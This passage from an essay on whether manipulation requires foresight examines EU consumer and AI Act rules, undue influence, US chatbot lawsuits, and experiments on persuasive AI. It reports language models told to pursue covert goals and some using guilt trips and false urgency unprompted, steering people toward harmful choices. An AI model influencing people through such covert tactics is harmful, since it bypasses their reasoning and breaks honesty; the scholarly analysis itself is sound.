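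The rule on exploiting misfortune is more lenient. Under Article 9(c), authorities must consider whether a trader exploited a misfortune "of which the trader is aware" and which is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. If the hospice fundraiser sold headstones instead, his story about the man who died in pain might leave the widow too upset to compare prices. The purposeful and knowing salesmen would meet the awareness condition, but the negligent one wouldn't, because he never read her file and so doesn't know she is bereaved.

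Marijn Sax (2025), in an encyclopedia entry on manipulation in consumer law, considers the rules on aggressive practices, which include this one, more promising for dealing with manipulation than the rules on misleading consumers. Oddly, the directive requires awareness for a wrong that closely resembles manipulation but no knowledge for the one that most resembles lying, even though lying, in the ordinary sense, depends on knowledge. The reason is probably practical. A false brochure misleads its readers whatever the agency knew, and somebody has to correct it, but a salesman who talks to a grieving customer may be doing nothing wrong unless he takes advantage of her grief.

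### The ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems whose techniques are subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", if the objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it describes the objective or effect in almost the same words. In both cases, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The first ban also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

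An earlier draft, the European Commission's 2021 proposal, covered subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, which sounds like an intention condition. The European Parliament's version of June 2023, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, already covered techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour. It required only that harm be "likely", whereas the final text requires it to be "reasonably likely". The Parliament's version also protected people from having their known or predicted personality traits exploited, which would have included Colin's anxious temperament. Under the final wording of the second ban, his temperament probably has to amount to a disability to qualify.

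The word "purposefully" seems to bring the intention condition back. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, interpret the word as describing the technique. A technique qualifies if its designers meant it to undermine people's free choice or if it "objectively" aims to. No human has to intend this. A system may learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because they earn good ratings from the people whose feedback trains it. The guidelines conclude that a company's intention to distort behaviour is enough for the ban but isn't necessary.

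The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). But they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission said when it announced them in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

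Foreseeability also appears in Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital states that the ban can apply even if the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it, did not intend significant harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative practice. But it also warns against assuming an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside the system and beyond their control, through "factors that may not be reasonably foreseeable". This warning is strange because the ban covers systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended it. A similar sentence made more sense in the 2021 proposal, where the ban required a purpose. The guidelines resolve this by reading the warning as a point about causes. If a user becomes depressed because of events in her life that the provider could not have known about,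 the resulting harm does not count against the system.

### Whether the Act prohibits an effect that nobody foresaw

Suppose a company releases a budgeting chatbot that makes some users so anxious about money that they cash in their pensions at a heavy loss, and nobody at the company foresaw this.

The Act prohibits the chatbot if its technique counts as manipulative and a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm. In a similar example from the guidelines, a chatbot meant to keep people healthy exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. Some users can reasonably be expected to follow this advice, and one of them might have a heart attack. If the provider took no suitable precautions, its good intentions make no difference.

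The case is harder when the fault lies in the chatbot but no test that anyone could reasonably have run would have revealed it. Before anyone is hurt, the ban doesn't seem to apply, because the harm isn't "reasonably likely" on the evidence anyone could have had. But the Act covers a distortion that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm, and "reasonably" doesn't qualify "causes". Read literally, the Act therefore prohibits the chatbot once people have lost their pensions, even though nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

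The guidelines make this outcome unlikely in practice. They tell authorities to consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took precautions. They also say that a system whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" isn't using purposefully manipulative techniques if its provider took appropriate measures against reasonably likely harms. They recommend reading the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator who follows the guidelines would therefore probably not penalise the company for the period before it could have known about the effect. After the first complaints, the effect becomes foreseeable, so the company can no longer rely on its ignorance.

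The fine is a separate question. Under Article 99(7) of the Act, authorities must consider "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" when setting it. The same phrase appears in the EU's data protection law, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the Court of Justice held that authorities can't fine a company under that law unless it acted at least negligently. If the court reads the AI Act the same way, a regulator might order a blameless company to withdraw its chatbot but could not fine it. This would resemble the view that a person can manipulate someone and still have a complete excuse.

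Foreseeability under the guidelines mostly concerns the harm rather than the effect on reasoning, so the Act doesn't contain the philosophers' knowledge condition, even when it protects the innocently ignorant. A company could know that its chatbot clouds people's judgement and still escape the ban because the harm is minor. If a charity's chatbot talked the widow into giving £2,000, a regulator would have to ask how badly she needed the money. The second ban probably wouldn't help her, because the guidelines exclude conditions such as loneliness that "may be experienced by any person". They accept that the first ban may still apply in such cases.

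The guidelines sometimes require more than foreseeability. Under the guidelines, a system that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them, but a provider does if it is aware of the unlawful discrimination and the likely harm and doesn't correct it. This is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s standard for knowledge.

Two newer bans in the Act mention foreseeability. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that, from 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks these rules if the system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design and the safeguards are inadequate. The EU's legislators could have worded the manipulation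 ban this way but wrote "effect" instead, which gives some support to the literal reading.

Some foreseeable harms may escape the manipulation ban. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that a chatbot could gradually worsen a user's mental health through months of conversations that each seem insignificant, and that the Act is unlikely to prevent this. The guidelines do recognise psychological harm that accumulates slowly, but in practice it is hard to show that the conversations caused it, because an unhappy person may also be getting worse for other reasons.

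No published decision appears to have applied either manipulation ban as of early October 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of general-purpose models about safety, security, copyright and training data. The Commission has also introduced tools for complaints and whistleblowers, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes, so a manipulation case may well start with a user's complaint.

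### Market manipulation

Financial law uses the word "manipulation" more freely than consumer law does. Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (2014), someone who spreads false or misleading information about a share manipulates the market if they "knew, or ought to have known" that it was. A blogger who repeats a rumour that a bank is failing, without making an obvious check, can therefore be a market manipulator even if they believe the rumour.

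This is a negligence standard, but it applies only to the information. The blogger's post must also give, or be likely to give, a false signal about the share, but the regulation doesn't require that he could have foreseen this. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, he must be at least negligent about a circumstance, the falsity of the rumour, but he needs no particular state of mind about the result.

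The same word has a different meaning in American law. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the US Supreme Court called "manipulative" virtually a term of art for securities markets and said it connotes "intentional or willful conduct". A careless blogger would therefore not be a manipulator under the main federal provision against securities fraud.

The European regulation is stricter with people who are likely to know more. If a director learns in that role that a takeover is coming and trades on it, she falls under the ban on insider dealing. The regulation assumes she understood that the information was confidential and price-sensitive, so there is no separate test of whether she did. If her neighbour hears about the takeover by chance and trades on it, the ban applies to him only if he knew or ought to have known that it was inside information.

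### Undue influence

English law goes further in favour of the weaker party through the doctrine of undue influence, which lets courts undo gifts and contracts. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords explained how a claimant can establish undue influence without direct proof of what happened. The claimant must show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation, as when a patient gives his doctor most of his savings. The court then infers undue influence unless the other party can show that the claimant decided freely. Evidence that the claimant took independent advice often helps to show this.

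In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law also presumes the trust. If Colin gave £20,000 to his doctor, he would not have to prove that he relied on her, but he would have to prove this for a gift to his friend.

The doctor can't answer the claim just by proving that she didn't know how much influence she had. The leading example is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), in which a woman joined an Anglican sisterhood, promised poverty and obedience, and gave nearly everything she owned to its Mother Superior. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. Nobody suggested that the Mother Superior had kept the money for herself. Lord Justice Cotton said that courts intervene in such cases on grounds of public policy, not because the recipient has done wrong. The woman would have been entitled to recover what remained of her property,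 but she sued about six years after leaving, which the majority thought was too late.

Judges have sometimes disagreed about how much misconduct the doctrine implies. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), though, the Court of Appeal undid an elderly man's gift of nearly £300,000 to a neighbour who had looked after him, and said that this didn't depend on her having behaved badly. Accordingly, the recipient has to give the money back, but the court doesn't fine her or declare her a manipulator.

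| Rule | What the influencer must know or foresee | How it treats a better-informed party |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading consumers (EU) | Nothing | No worse than anyone else |
| Vulnerable groups, Article 5(3) (EU) | A reasonable trader would have foreseen the vulnerability | A trader who can be expected to know more must foresee more |
| Exploiting a misfortune, Article 9(c) (EU) | Actual awareness of the misfortune | Knowing more makes the rule easier to break |
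| Manipulation ban, AI Act (EU) | No intention; on the guidelines, foreseeability of the harm matters | Authorities may use existing scientific knowledge, even if the company ignored it |
| False market information (EU) | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was misleading | Professionals ought to know more |
| Undue influence (England) | Nothing | Often has to prove that the other party decided freely |

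Of these doctrines, undue influence is the strictest on the better-informed party in matters of proof, since she may have to disprove an influence that nobody has directly shown. Its penalties are far from the strictest. The doctrine depends on trust, not expertise. A neighbour with no training can lose a gift from an old man because he relied on her. A doctor who is an expert in persuasion is treated like any other buyer when she buys a car from a stranger.

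### Lawsuits in the United States

American families who blame chatbots or social media for injuring their children have mostly sued for negligence and defective products. These claims depend on whether the danger was foreseeable, so a court can decide them without deciding whether a product manipulated anyone. Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* that US courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which made it hard to sue without finding a specific human mistake. More recently, courts have begun to ask whether an AI product's design was dangerous in foreseeable use.

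Gervais and Nay's main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on chatbots designed to seem human, and that the danger to children was foreseeable. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge reasoned that, if Garcia's allegations were true, releasing the product had created a foreseeable risk of harm, which was enough to establish a duty of care. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. In July she refused to certify an early appeal, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle.

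The ruling is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. At that stage a judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true, and because the case settled, no jury tested them. No court has found that the company could have foreseen what happened to Garcia's son.

The parties in *Raine v. OpenAI* disagree about foreseeability. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide, alleging that his death was the predictable result of deliberate design choices in ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm partly to his "unforeseeable use" of the product and to his breaking its terms of use. Breaking the terms is not very convincing evidence that his use was unforeseeable, because a company can forbid something and still expect many teenagers to do it. It may matter more to how a jury would divide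 responsibility. Both documents contain the parties' claims, not court findings.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users adequately. A young woman had sued them, saying that their platforms had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Under California's standard jury instructions, a company is liable for negligent failure to warn only if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that its product was dangerous when used in a foreseeable way. The jury awarded the woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and the companies said they would appeal.

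In California, a jury can award punitive damages like those only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety, which is at least recklessness, so the jury concluded that the companies had done more than negligently overlook a danger. But it was judging their attitude to a health risk. It didn't have to decide whether the platforms had bypassed the young woman's reasoning, or whether anyone had foreseen that they would.

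In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The case was about whether Meta's statements had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms, so it is even less informative about persuasive design.

### Why a legal test isn't a definition

A law that matches a theory of manipulation is weak support for it, because almost any theory matches one of these laws and most of them weren't written to say what manipulation is. The AI Act mentions effects, as Barnhill does, and the US Supreme Court mentions intention, as Noggle does. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, a person who is merely negligent can count as a manipulator.

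The AI Act works largely like a product safety law. A regulator should take a faulty kettle off the shelves even if nobody could have predicted the fault. For the same reason, a regulator can sensibly ban a chatbot for its effects without deciding whether anyone has manipulated its users.

Difficulties of proof also shape these rules, especially when partly hidden techniques reach many people at once. Sax mentions a proposal to consider whether deliberate design choices can reasonably be expected to manipulate at least some people, instead of examining intention in each case. That may be a very good rule for companies, but it doesn't show that a person who makes such a choice without foreseeing the result is a manipulator. Similarly, speed cameras record speed regardless of drivers' reasons, but this doesn't show that reasons never matter to dangerous driving.

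An "ought to have known" standard also works as a deterrent, because it gives people less reason to stay ignorant. A legislature can adopt this negligence standard for that reason alone, whatever it thinks "manipulate" means.

Gervais and Nay doubt that intention means the same thing in law as elsewhere, so the legal rules that require it may not tell us much about the concept. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what was in someone's mind. Courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to companies that have no minds, and use it to decide who should bear blame or risk. On their view, a court could treat a chatbot's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold its owner responsible, without implying that the chatbot wanted anything.

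The law shows that a single case can raise several separate questions. An English court can order the return of a gift without finding fault, while a European regulator may need to find at least negligence before it can impose a fine, and a California jury must find conscious disregard or worse before it can punish. These rules fit the view of critics of the knowledge condition, who hold that foresight determines blame and not what happened to the target. But a defender of the condition can accept the rules too, because the English court can give Miss Allcard a claim to her property without saying that the Mother Superior manipulated anyone.

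## What persuasive AI systems can be said to know about their effects

A court can hold a company liable for a chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot expected to affect anyone. But if the chatbot itself is the alleged manipulator, the knowledge condition applies to it, and we have to determine what it could have foreseen. This is harder than with a person, because "the system knows how people will respond" can mean at least three things.

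Suppose the hospice charity replaces its callers with a chatbot, which sends the widow the story about the man who died in pain. It might "know" how she will respond in any of these senses:

- **Prediction.** Before it writes to her, the chatbot estimates how much she would give in response to each of several messages. It sends the story because that estimate is the highest.
- **Training.** In earlier conversations, training strengthened whatever the chatbot tended to write just before donors gave a lot. It now produces the story readily, but makes no estimate when it writes to her.
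- **Description.** If someone asks how the story would affect a woman whose husband has just died, the chatbot answers that guilt would make it hard for her to think about what she can afford.

A system can know about its effects in one of these senses but not the others. A chatbot trained on psychology textbooks may describe guilt trips very well without using that knowledge when it writes to donors. A program trained only on donation totals may be very good at getting money out of grieving people but unable to answer a question about grief.

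Prediction comes closest to what we ordinarily mean by foresight, but an estimate that the widow will give £400 covers only the outcome, not the defective way she comes to give it. A system could predict every donation to the pound without representing any difference between donors who have thought it over and those who are unable to.

### Steering people by feedback

A system can steer someone without predicting anything. A thermostat keeps a house at a steady temperature by turning the heating on when the house gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. It doesn't forecast the temperature or have any information about why the house is cold. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, applies this comparison to glasses that add computer-generated people and objects to what the wearer sees. The wearer corresponds to the house, and a sponsor's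 goal to the target temperature. The system influences the wearer, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats these steps.

In Rosenberg's example, a man in a coffeehouse overhears a couple talking about their new car, without realising that his glasses have generated the couple. If he pays attention when they mention the engine, they say more about it. If his attention fades when they mention the sound system, they drop the subject.

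A very simple rule can produce this behaviour. The couple stay on a topic while he looks interested and switch when he doesn't. Suppose each remark about the engine has a 60 per cent chance of holding his attention, and each remark about the sound system has a 20 per cent chance. On average, the couple will make 2.5 remarks about the engine before they switch, but only 1.25 about the sound system, so they will talk about the engine two thirds of the time. The rule stores nothing except his latest reaction and makes no forecasts, but the conversation still drifts towards whatever holds his attention.

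The rule also has no information about whether he is interested in the engine because he has a caravan to tow or because it makes him feel young, so it would respond in the same way to both. Since it foresees nothing, it doesn't manipulate him under a knowledge condition that looks only at the system. It may still manipulate him on Pepp and colleagues' account, if the couple keep talking about the engine partly because this bypasses his reasoning.

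The thermostat shows how little a system needs to steer someone, but it poorly describes the glasses Rosenberg has in mind. He imagines AI models that use cameras and other sensors to assess the wearer's emotions and intentions, so they would have plenty of information to base predictions on. His argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment. He proposes banning real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact, and the ban would apply whether or not the systems foresaw their effects.

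### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, provide a useful starting point for describing manipulation that designers didn't intend. They propose four axes along which definitions can vary:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would increase the system's reward, or reduce its loss, during training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
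- **Covertness:** the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off, on some standard of what would have happened otherwise.

Foresight is not one of the axes, though intent comes close to it, because planning requires some expectation about results. A system can have an incentive without any such expectation. For example, a chatbot rewarded for donations has an incentive to upset widows even if it never finds a story that upsets them. Manipulative behaviour does not require an incentive either, since an untrained system with random settings has a tiny chance of producing exactly the same messages.

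Carroll and colleagues think a definition of manipulation without intent would be too broad. Learning systems sometimes try actions more or less at random to find out what happens. If one of these covertly harms someone and happens to earn reward, the system seems to have done it by accident. As with the stranger who upset Daniel on the train, a knowledge condition can explain why the harm seems accidental, at least until the system has repeated the action often enough to learn what it does.

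Outside observers can't easily tell whether a system is planning. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether it adapts its behaviour in ways that maintain or increase its influence. But the simple rule in the coffeehouse would pass this test, because it changes the subject whenever the man looks bored. A better sign of prediction is that the system responds to new information about a person before seeing how that person reacts. Suppose the charity tells its chatbot that a donor is a retired grief counsellor who dislikes sad appeals, and the chatbot immediately switches to figures about nursing costs. Feedback from that donor can't explain the switch, but habit still might, since texts for professionals usually contain more figures.

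Designers can also try to prevent a system from making certain predictions, for example by training it with a deliberately inaccurate model in which its messages have no effect on the user's mood. The system can still upset people, but it can't choose a message because it expects the message to upset them. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that repeated retraining and tuning might still favour manipulative strategies, even when each version of a system optimises only short-term results. If a company always keeps the version that earns the most, its choices create a feedback loop that can favour manipulation even though the system doesn't predict its effect on users' moods.

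### A four-part test for aiming at an outcome

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* reports a more exact test of whether an AI system aims at an outcome. It credits the test to Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), which based it on criminal law so that programmers and courts could apply it to algorithms that learn their own behaviour. The two papers' versions of the test differ in ways that matter for the knowledge condition.

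| Part | Ashton's version | Version in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system could have acted differently | Other actions were possible |
| 2 | It can observe or infer the result | It can recognise when the outcome happens |
| 3 | On its own current estimate, the action can cause the result | It predicts that the action will lead to the outcome |
| 4 | It aims at the result, or it had alternatives that it estimated were less likely to cause it | The outcome is advantageous to it |

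The third part is itself a knowledge condition. In Ashton's version, the system must foresee the result as possible but need not think it likely. He mentions an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but who still intends to kill. If we required a prediction that the shot *will* kill, the assassin would not count as intending to kill, much as a threshold of foreseeability excused the fundraiser whose story had a 2 per cent chance of working.

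Ashton's condition is also stricter than reasonable foreseeability in one respect, because it uses the system's own estimate rather than a reasonable observer's. A chatbot that missed an obvious risk of overwhelming the widow would not count as intending to overwhelm her, even if a person who missed the same risk would have been careless.

A system that predicts responses can satisfy the third part, but only for the results it predicts. If the chatbot estimates how much the widow will give, it can aim at her gift, but it can't aim at clouding her judgement unless it also has some estimate of that. Being able to describe the effect isn't enough, because the system must have had the estimate when it acted. A description it gives afterwards is at most evidence that it did.

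Training is a harder case. Some reinforcement learning systems are "model-free", which means they learn which actions tend to bring rewards without building a model of how the world responds. Ashton says that such a system might never explicitly predict the result of an action, but that it plans implicitly, because the rewards it expects from earlier choices reflect information about later states. For example, the chatbot may have learned that asking about a donor's husband is worth £90 on average, while describing the charity's accounts is worth £20. The £90 reflects everything that usually follows the question, including any tears, but the chatbot has no separate estimate of whether the donor will cry, so at most it foresees the money.

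The fourth part also changed between the two versions. Under Ashton's wording, the knowing fundraiser aims to overwhelm the widow, because he foresaw that his story would do this and could have said something less upsetting. Ashton defends the wording by comparing it with how courts infer aims. Someone who knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny meaning any harm. But Ashton's wording makes foresight and an available alternative sufficient for intent, which is too broad, because it implies that the surgeon intends to sway her patient whichever figure she puts first.

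*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a formal account of intention in AI agents, also defines intention by the agent's own model. But it requires that the agent want the result, so foreseen side effects don't count as intended.

Ashton was optimistic about applying his test because people with access to an algorithm can inspect its estimates, whereas jurors can't directly observe what a defendant expected. Such inspection is possible when a program stores its estimates in a table. It is harder with language models because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, any model of the world they have is often implicit and difficult to access.

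### Skill without a better understanding of people

Experiments on persuasion by current AI systems mostly measure how far people's views move. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first experiment, the AI systems moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had chosen the issues and had each done about eight hours of paid research.

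In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had chatted with an AI gave about 15p more, on average, than those who had chatted with professional canvassers.

These results are impressive, but the effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A similar follow-up to the donation experiment found no detectable effect on new donations.

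The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The limited version still matched experts, so the AI may have some model of the people it talks to, but its advantage over experts doesn't appear to depend on understanding people better.

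The coaching also shows that people can know what works without being able to do it. Forty-three debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them which of their conversations had changed people's minds and what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

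The experiments provide little evidence about whether the models foresaw their effects. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people by giving them information, because earlier research had found this effective. So if anyone foresaw that a large amount of information would work, it was the researchers.

It also isn't clear that the route was defective, since giving people facts to assess is usually honest persuasion. However, participants were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may have given people less opportunity to think of counterarguments, which would make the route defective. But attitudes formed without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effects didn't fade faster than the human persuaders'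 did. Even if the AI did overwhelm people, the main results don't show that it expected to.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it influences people. Its nine studies, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covered public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. Another third chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal but was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest chatted with the same model, which was told to pursue its goal using specific manipulative tactics.

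Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of responses when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini was given only a goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's views about policy or their willingness to act on them. With investments, the instructed version was better at strengthening existing opinions, but not at reversing opinions or getting people to stake money. With health supplements, it was better at reversing opinions, while the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening them.

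The 30.3 per cent mostly shows that the model follows instructions, since the researchers supplied the tactics. The 8.8 per cent is more interesting because nobody asked the model to use them. But appeals to fear and guilt, which were among the most common tactics, were more frequent in conversations where people moved less in the model's direction. If the model had chosen these tactics by accurately predicting their effects, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps it was imitating how people argue about politics. Or it may have used fear and guilt with people who were already resisting, in which case the tactics could have helped a little even though those people moved less overall. We can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

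The evaluation shows that the model is skilled at influencing people in some areas and sometimes uses manipulative tactics unprompted, but not that it foresaw how those tactics would affect anyone's reasoning.

### Agents with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, come closer to testing whether a system models its target. In a randomised trial, 233 people considered hypothetical problems about money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some talked to a neutral agent that tried to help them. Others talked to an agent with a hidden objective and instructions to influence them covertly. The rest talked to a similar agent that also had a set of established psychological tactics.

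When the problem was emotional, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases after talking to the neutral agent, 42.3 per cent after talking to the agent with a hidden objective, and 41.5 per cent after talking to the one that also had tactics. When the problem was financial, they switched in about 60 per cent of cases with both manipulative agents. The figure for the neutral agent is 35.8 per cent in the paper's abstract and 28.3 per cent in its results section, but both are much lower than 60 per cent.

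Giving an agent tactics made no detectable difference to these choices, as in the DeepMind policy conversations, but the agent that had them used them differently in the two settings. It created urgency in 3.0 per cent of its responses about money and 0.3 per cent of those about emotions, while it used guilt trips in 2.4 per cent and 5.1 per cent respectively. Sabour and colleagues describe this as tailoring tactics to people's vulnerabilities in each context.

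This is some evidence that the agent represents a person's situation, but weak evidence that it models the person. False deadlines are presumably more common in writing about shopping than about quarrels, so an agent could reproduce this pattern without any expectations about the individual. The evidence that it models the person would be stronger if the agent treated two people with the same problem differently because of what each had told it.

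These agents had instructions to be covert, so hiding their objective doesn't necessarily mean they foresaw that openness would put people off. The researchers may again be the ones who foresaw it.

### How to test for foresight

In all three sets of experiments, researchers gave the models a goal or a strategy. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, notes that earlier work on models' persuasive strategies has relied on explicit instructions to persuade. Studying models without such instructions can reveal which techniques they use by default, but a model might use one without expecting it to have any effect.

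A direct test would be to ask a model to forecast a message's effect before sending it, then compare the forecast with what happens. The forecast would need to cover the route by which the message works as well as the outcome. For example, the charity could ask its chatbot to predict how much a donor will give today and how much she would still be glad to have given after thinking about it for a week. If it predicts £400 and £50 for newly bereaved donors who hear the story, and their gifts and later answers are close to those figures, it has foreseen that they won't be glad to have given most of the money. That is strong evidence that it has foreseen a defective route. If it predicts only the £400, it may just have learned that the story brings in money.

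A chatbot might accurately forecast a message's effect without using that forecast to decide what to write. Researchers could test this by changing one fact, such as whether a donor's husband died three weeks or ten years ago. If the forecast and the message both change, the forecast may well be influencing the chatbot's choice. If only the forecast changes, the chatbot can describe the effect but doesn't seem to be using that description.

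The main results of the three sets of experiments include no comparison of this kind, so they leave open whether the models foresaw defective routes.

### Whether any of this is knowledge

The case for saying that language models have knowledge of their effects starts with their training to predict text, much of which records how people respond to guilt, flattery and fear. A model can better predict what a grieving woman will write next if it represents that she is grieving. Carroll and colleagues cite some evidence that language models learn to infer and represent the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text, though other researchers dispute this. Carroll and colleagues also mention a model that learned only from transcripts of a board game and came to represent the positions on the board. If something similar happens with people's emotions, a chatbot may have quite detailed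 information about how its story will affect the widow.

Someone who denies that this is knowledge has to say what is missing, without setting a standard that many people would fail. Owen, for example, could foresee that sulking would work on his partner even if he didn't understand why. Ashton similarly assumes that intention doesn't require a human brain.

The case against is that imitation could produce the same behaviour. Novels and internet forums are full of guilt trips, so a chatbot may write one because one often comes next in conversations like this. When it explains guilt, it may draw on quite different texts. A person who knows that a story will overwhelm a widow can hold it back for that reason. If what the chatbot can say about grief never affects what it sends to grieving people, it is misleading to say that it knew what it was doing.

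Carroll and colleagues raise the further difficulty that an AI system may use different concepts from people. Its planning might involve nothing that we would recognise as the widow's judgement, even if its message clouds her judgement. It might then be wrong to say either that the system knew it was clouding her judgement or that it had no idea what its message would do.

A defender of the knowledge condition need only ask whether a system has an expectation about the route and whether that expectation affects what it writes, not whether chatbots have beliefs in the full sense. A language model, unlike a thermostat, might have such an expectation, and researchers can at least partly test for it. This wouldn't resolve every case, since the condition excludes nothing for a perfect predictor like Petrov's butler.

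But a condition of *reasonable* foreseeability also covers effects that the influencer should have expected but didn't, and it is unclear how to apply this to a machine. Ashton considers whether courts will need a "reasonable algorithm" standard. He points out that people can judge what other people ought to know because they share so much experience, whereas algorithms come in many designs and may lack any given piece of knowledge.

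We could instead ask what a reasonable person would expect if they had the chatbot's evidence. Someone who had read the widow's file and a great deal of psychology would easily foresee that the story might overwhelm her, so the chatbot would meet the condition. A program that had only donation totals would not meet it. But we hold negligent people to this standard because they could have noticed the risk and taken more care. If a chatbot can't do that, calling the effect foreseeable means only that somebody else with the same evidence would have foreseen it. The sulking toddler raised the same problem, but he will eventually learn to notice how his sulking affects his parents, whereas a chatbot may need the people who train and deploy it to notice its effects for it.

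## What the people who control persuasive systems could have foreseen

A web designer who wants a good sales page can leave the choice to A/B testing software, which shows different versions to randomly chosen visitors and compares the results. Some of this software then automatically shows everyone the winning version. That version may rely on dark patterns, design tricks that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a countdown to a deadline that doesn't exist. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) uses an unsuspecting designer like this as a counterexample to theories that require a manipulative intention. Many people would call her page manipulative, although she only meant to make a good one.

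What she could have foreseen depends on where the versions came from. If she wrote one with a false countdown, she knew about the trick but not that it would win. But the software may have assembled the winner from hundreds of headlines, buttons and timers, in a combination she has never seen. Even then, she knows that the software scores pages only by how much they sell. Klenk argues that wherever people reward effective influence, there is a strong incentive to turn from rational persuasion to manipulation. So she can foresee that a trick may win, and she can look at the page to check whether one has.

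A chatbot is harder to check because it may write a different message to every donor, and a message that is harmless to most of them may stop a widow from thinking clearly. The people who control the chatbot may be able to foresee this kind of effect but not any particular instance of it. Similarly, someone who pays for an open bar at a party of 200 can expect that somebody will drink too much but can't say who.

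### What developers, deployers and users can see

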